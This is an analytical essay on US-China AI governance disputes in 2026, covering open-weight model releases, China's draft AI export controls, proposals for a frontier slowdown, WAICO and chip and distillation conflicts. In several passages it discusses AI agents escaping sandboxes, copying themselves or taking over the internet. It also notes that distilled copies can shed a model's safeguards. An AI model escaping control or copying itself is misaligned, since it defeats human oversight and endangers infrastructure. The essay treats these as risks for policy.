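In July, Xi urged countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei make a more detailed case, summarised in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). A country that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the system, and may lose access whenever the owner chooses. Switching to a domestic closed model solves the first two problems, but only having the weights solves the third.

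Open weights also help defenders. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and security, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model after the July intrusion to do in hours what would usually take days, without having to send sensitive data to another company.

China's reasons for publishing model weights are partly self-interested. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China has 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing weights partly makes up for this shortage, because developers around the world improve the models for free and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to the models. Zhang expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them.

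Critics object that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap holds, by next summer anyone will be able to download a model with an ability that Anthropic restricts to vetted organisations today.

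Graham Webster of Stanford University replies in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that a model is dangerous only in combination with its user. A team of experts with vast computing resources was running Anthropic's Mythos when it found its alarming software flaws, and the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity. This is reassuring about the largest models but less so about small ones, because Anthropic's $20.40 attack used a reduced version of GLM-5.3.

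Opinion on open weights varies within each country. The Chinese scholar Huang Li wants the government to bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed three tiers: companies would only have to file basic models, frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive models would in principle stay closed. In the United States, nearly 200 start-ups have urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and Hedlin wants Americans to build safer open models of their own.

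### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Companies must already register any covered transfer before it happens. The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others. Alex Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the technical criteria, a selection of which follows.

| Technology | Proposed rule | What brings it under the rule |
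|---|---|---|
| AI with strong hacking abilities | Ban | High success at running malicious code, escaping sandboxes and copying itself |
| Models trained on "core data" | Ban | Data whose leak could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or public order |
| Advanced agents for highly sensitive work | Ban | Use in critical infrastructure, core government affairs or the military |
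| Frontier models | Licence | At least 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters or a place in a top-ten ranking |
| AI chip designs | Licence | New architectures and instruction sets |
| Translation systems | Licence | Languages spoken in China |

The rule in the first row treats escape and self-copying as dangerous abilities, much as a Western frontier safety framework would. But it applies only to exports, so a Chinese company could still build a model with these abilities and use it in China.

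The 10^26-operation threshold is the same as in California's SB 53. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth as much. The two-trillion-parameter threshold matters more for now, because four Chinese models exceed it, including Kimi K3. The ranking rule, unusually, covers models in the global top ten for usage or safety as well as performance, so a Chinese company could need an export licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world.

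China would still support open models under the draft export rules. The rules exclude technology that is already public and would give open-source exports automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A company with a very large model therefore has a reason to publish it before the rules become final. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that officials could later narrow or withdraw automatic licensing.

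The purpose of the controls is harder to settle. China's commerce ministry says they will keep AI under human control and stop "non-state actors" from attacking critical infrastructure. The Indian Express sees them as a means of leverage, because some of the controlled items, such as chip designs, carry no obvious risk of misuse, and because foreigners could still use the controlled models as an online service, which leaves them dependent on a Chinese supplier.

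The point about chips is persuasive, but the one about online services is weaker. A company that runs its own service can watch for abuse and cut off abusers, so a regulator concerned only with safety might also prefer services to downloads. The ban on AI that escapes sandboxes is hard to explain as trade policy. The ministries probably had both safety and trade in mind.

The dispute over open weights limits safety cooperation without blocking it. Open weights help in one respect, because British and American officials could evaluate Kimi K3 without asking China to hand it over. According to an essay in Lawfare, neither government is likely to be happy once anyone can download a powerful hacking tool. But a shared rule on when to withhold weights would be difficult to negotiate, because it would restrict Chinese companies much more than American ones.

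In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer argues that a major security incident might turn the Chinese government against open releases of AI models. But she thinks China's record on COVID-19 suggests that it would close itself off rather than share what had happened. That would be the worst response for other countries, which would already have copies of the model and would need to know what had gone wrong.

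### Who would stay ahead in a slowdown?

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI. He predicted that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He wrote that China would have to cooperate. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and that the United States should keep restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the machines to make them.

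The Chinese government objected to the second half. Asked about this essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering", along with "confrontation and vicious competition", would disrupt global AI governance. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

The objection has some merit. Amodei was asking China, which is behind, to stop catching up, and asking the United States to keep withholding chips from it. The best defence of this combination is that a large lead makes it possible to slow down. A laboratory that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be first. But a Chinese official could accept this argument and still not see why China should be the one to stay behind.

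China may also think it has more time. Kyle Chan argues in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies, which are short of computing power, believe rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off, and that officials seem to agree. They would then have less reason to give up growth to avoid a crisis they don't expect soon. This can't be the whole official view, because TC260 warned of signs of self-improvement four days before Chan's article appeared.

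Another reason for calm, Webster reports, is that several Chinese experts expect the Americans to face any new danger first, which would give China time to react. Relying on that delay is reasonable if the danger stays inside an American laboratory, but not if AI agents escape, because they might be inside a Chinese power company's network before anyone in Beijing has heard of them.

Which country benefited from "slowing down" would depend on what the term meant. If both countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the largest Chinese models could grow fivefold before they reached the limit, whereas Colville puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about that level already. China would have a chance to catch up. If both instead agreed to halve their rate of progress, China would stay behind for longer, which would suit Amodei's wish to keep an American lead. Either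 agreement would be hard to check, and better training methods could produce a stronger model within the same limit on operations. Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this, according to a Reuters story in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper.

The American government doesn't want a slowdown either. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called efforts to constrain the technology a "sick conspiracy". Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Trump sided with Beijing against restraint in the same month that the two governments agreed to talk about AI risks. The main division here separates some Western laboratories and researchers from both governments.

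This dispute blocks a joint slowdown, and would even if China changed its mind, but it hasn't blocked narrower work. Schaefer's explanation is that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If so, Chinese officials could discuss how to test a model or report an accident, as long as nobody asked them to stop building models.

### Rules from Shanghai, Brussels or Washington

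China says that the UN, where developing countries have a say, should be at the centre of AI governance. It has also created its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all of them as countries of the Global South, a term that usually means the developing world. This is a broad use of the term, since the members include Russia and, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, Belarus and Serbia.

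Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also set up to offer developing countries something before Washington did. The bank offered loans, while WAICO's main attraction is access to AI models, which many countries already have because the models are free to download. In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. Schaefer thinks WAICO's offer is more attractive than those of China's earlier technology organisations, which were not very successful, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before calling it a success.

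How WAICO will fit with the UN is unclear. When a Chinese reporter asked about this, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China was committed to governance "under the UN framework", but did not say which body would do what (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, so the UN does not seem to regard WAICO as a rival yet.

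China's best argument is that a club of rich countries is unfair. Most countries have no frontier laboratory and little say in such a club, but an AI-designed virus or an escaped agent could harm any of them. The best reply is that a few governments with their own testing institutes can agree on how to measure a dangerous ability much faster than a large assembly can, and that nearly all the relevant models come from two countries anyway.

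Critics also distrust the rules that China would write. Chatham House argues that "human control" in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the CAC. The CAC's July initiative on AI agents promises respect for "diverse governance models", but Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that China would put this promise above its political preferences. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own government data to avoid depending on Chinese models.

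The United States prefers smaller groups of partners. On 15 November, it and nine other countries, including India, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains under Pax Silica, an American initiative. India's participation means the group isn't purely Western. The declaration is about who can be trusted with the technology rather than how to test it.

Four days later, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News reports differ on what he said next. Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "any form of globalist regulation". Someone who opposes only "globalist" rules could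 still accept strict American ones. But in both reports, Trump also rejected "anything to control" or stifle the technology in the same sentence, so the broader reading is hard to dismiss.

Not all Western leaders share Trump's opposition to global AI regulation. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Carney is closer to Xi than to Trump on whether the world needs common rules, but that doesn't mean Canada would want those rules to come from Shanghai.

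The split between Europe and the United States was already visible at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Sixty nations endorsed a final statement calling for "inclusive" and "open" AI, but the United States and Britain did not (TVC News, *U.S. pushes for less AI regulation at Paris Summit*, 2025). Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and urged allies to regulate lightly. Britain's government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

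The EU has begun to apply binding duties to developers of frontier models, including American companies, while Trump has tried to stop even American states from regulating AI. Chinese diplomats would find support for enforceable rules in Brussels and other European capitals, but they would have to explain why Chinese law treats political content as a safety risk.

This dispute blocks global rules that would bind both powers, because the United States won't accept them, but it only limits other kinds of cooperation. Two testing institutes, for example, can compare methods without belonging to the same organisation. Duplication is the more likely problem. If WAICO and the Western groups define a reportable AI incident differently, a government that receives an alert may not agree that the event counts as one.

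### Chips, closed models and copying

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China mainly to stay ahead. Lawfare's contributors found that nearly every AI researcher they talked to in China complained of a shortage of computing power, and concluded that the controls are imperfect "but they're biting". Higher American spending widens the gap. Cheung and Wang report that in 2025 the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion.

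The safety argument for chip export controls is that a rival with fewer chips will take longer to build dangerous systems. But if Cheung and Wang are right, the chip shortage is also one reason China publishes its model weights. American policy may therefore be encouraging the practice that many American critics consider the most dangerous.

Access to finished models became a point of dispute in June. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the risk analysts at RANE (2026). AI Under Heaven's *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West* reports that Anthropic responded by suspending the models for all its customers, including Americans. The order was in effect for only part of June.

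The United States had an understandable reason for such an order, since these models can find flaws in software that runs hospitals and power stations. But the order applied equally to Chinese intelligence officers and British safety researchers. It also confirmed Zhang and Xu's warning that the owner of a closed model can cut off its users at any time, which strengthened the case for Chinese open models. And it could not keep the ability scarce for long. By early July, RANE considered Z.ai's GLM-5.2 almost as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, though British and American government testers still placed the top Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking.

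The accusations of copying concern distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. A company might ask a rival's model a million questions and train its own model to give similar answers. The copy can gain much of the original's skill without its safeguards, because the company does not need to ask any questions that the original would refuse.

After Kimi K3 appeared in July, American officials accused Moonshot of using Fable 5 in this way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP". Moonshot denied it. Just Security, an American law and policy site, finds the allegation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks there was too little time for Fable 5 to have had any effect. His argument doesn't rule out copying from older models. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies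 accused Chinese developers more broadly of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* that the accusations have no factual basis and amount to "AI hegemonism", and added that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. CSET points out that the ministry was denying the practice while calling it widespread in both countries. By September the ministry was relying on the second argument, describing distillation as "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This is the better defence because it doesn't depend on what any one company did.

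Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security applies to all of this. It is a fair criticism of an order that shut out every foreigner, but it also applies to China's own October draft. The licence rules extend to software that translates languages spoken in China, and the same package covers solar panels and gene therapy. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". American officials could quote the same words against Moonshot.

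In August, a social media account linked to Chinese state television called for all participants to jointly draw "a clear distinction" between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Controls on AI that copies itself would pass this sensible test on either side, but chip rules meant to preserve a lead or gain leverage over a rival would be much harder to justify.

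The same post demanded that the United States prove its companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. China didn't hold to this demand, which would have blocked cooperation altogether. Within a month it had agreed to the incident channel, although the chip controls were still in place and Washington had offered no such proof. The fight over technology limits cooperation more than the other disputes do, because it affects what officials are willing to show each other. An American who believes that Chinese companies steal models won't lend one to a Chinese laboratory for safety tests, and a Chinese official who expects new sanctions has little reason to report that a Chinese model has escaped.
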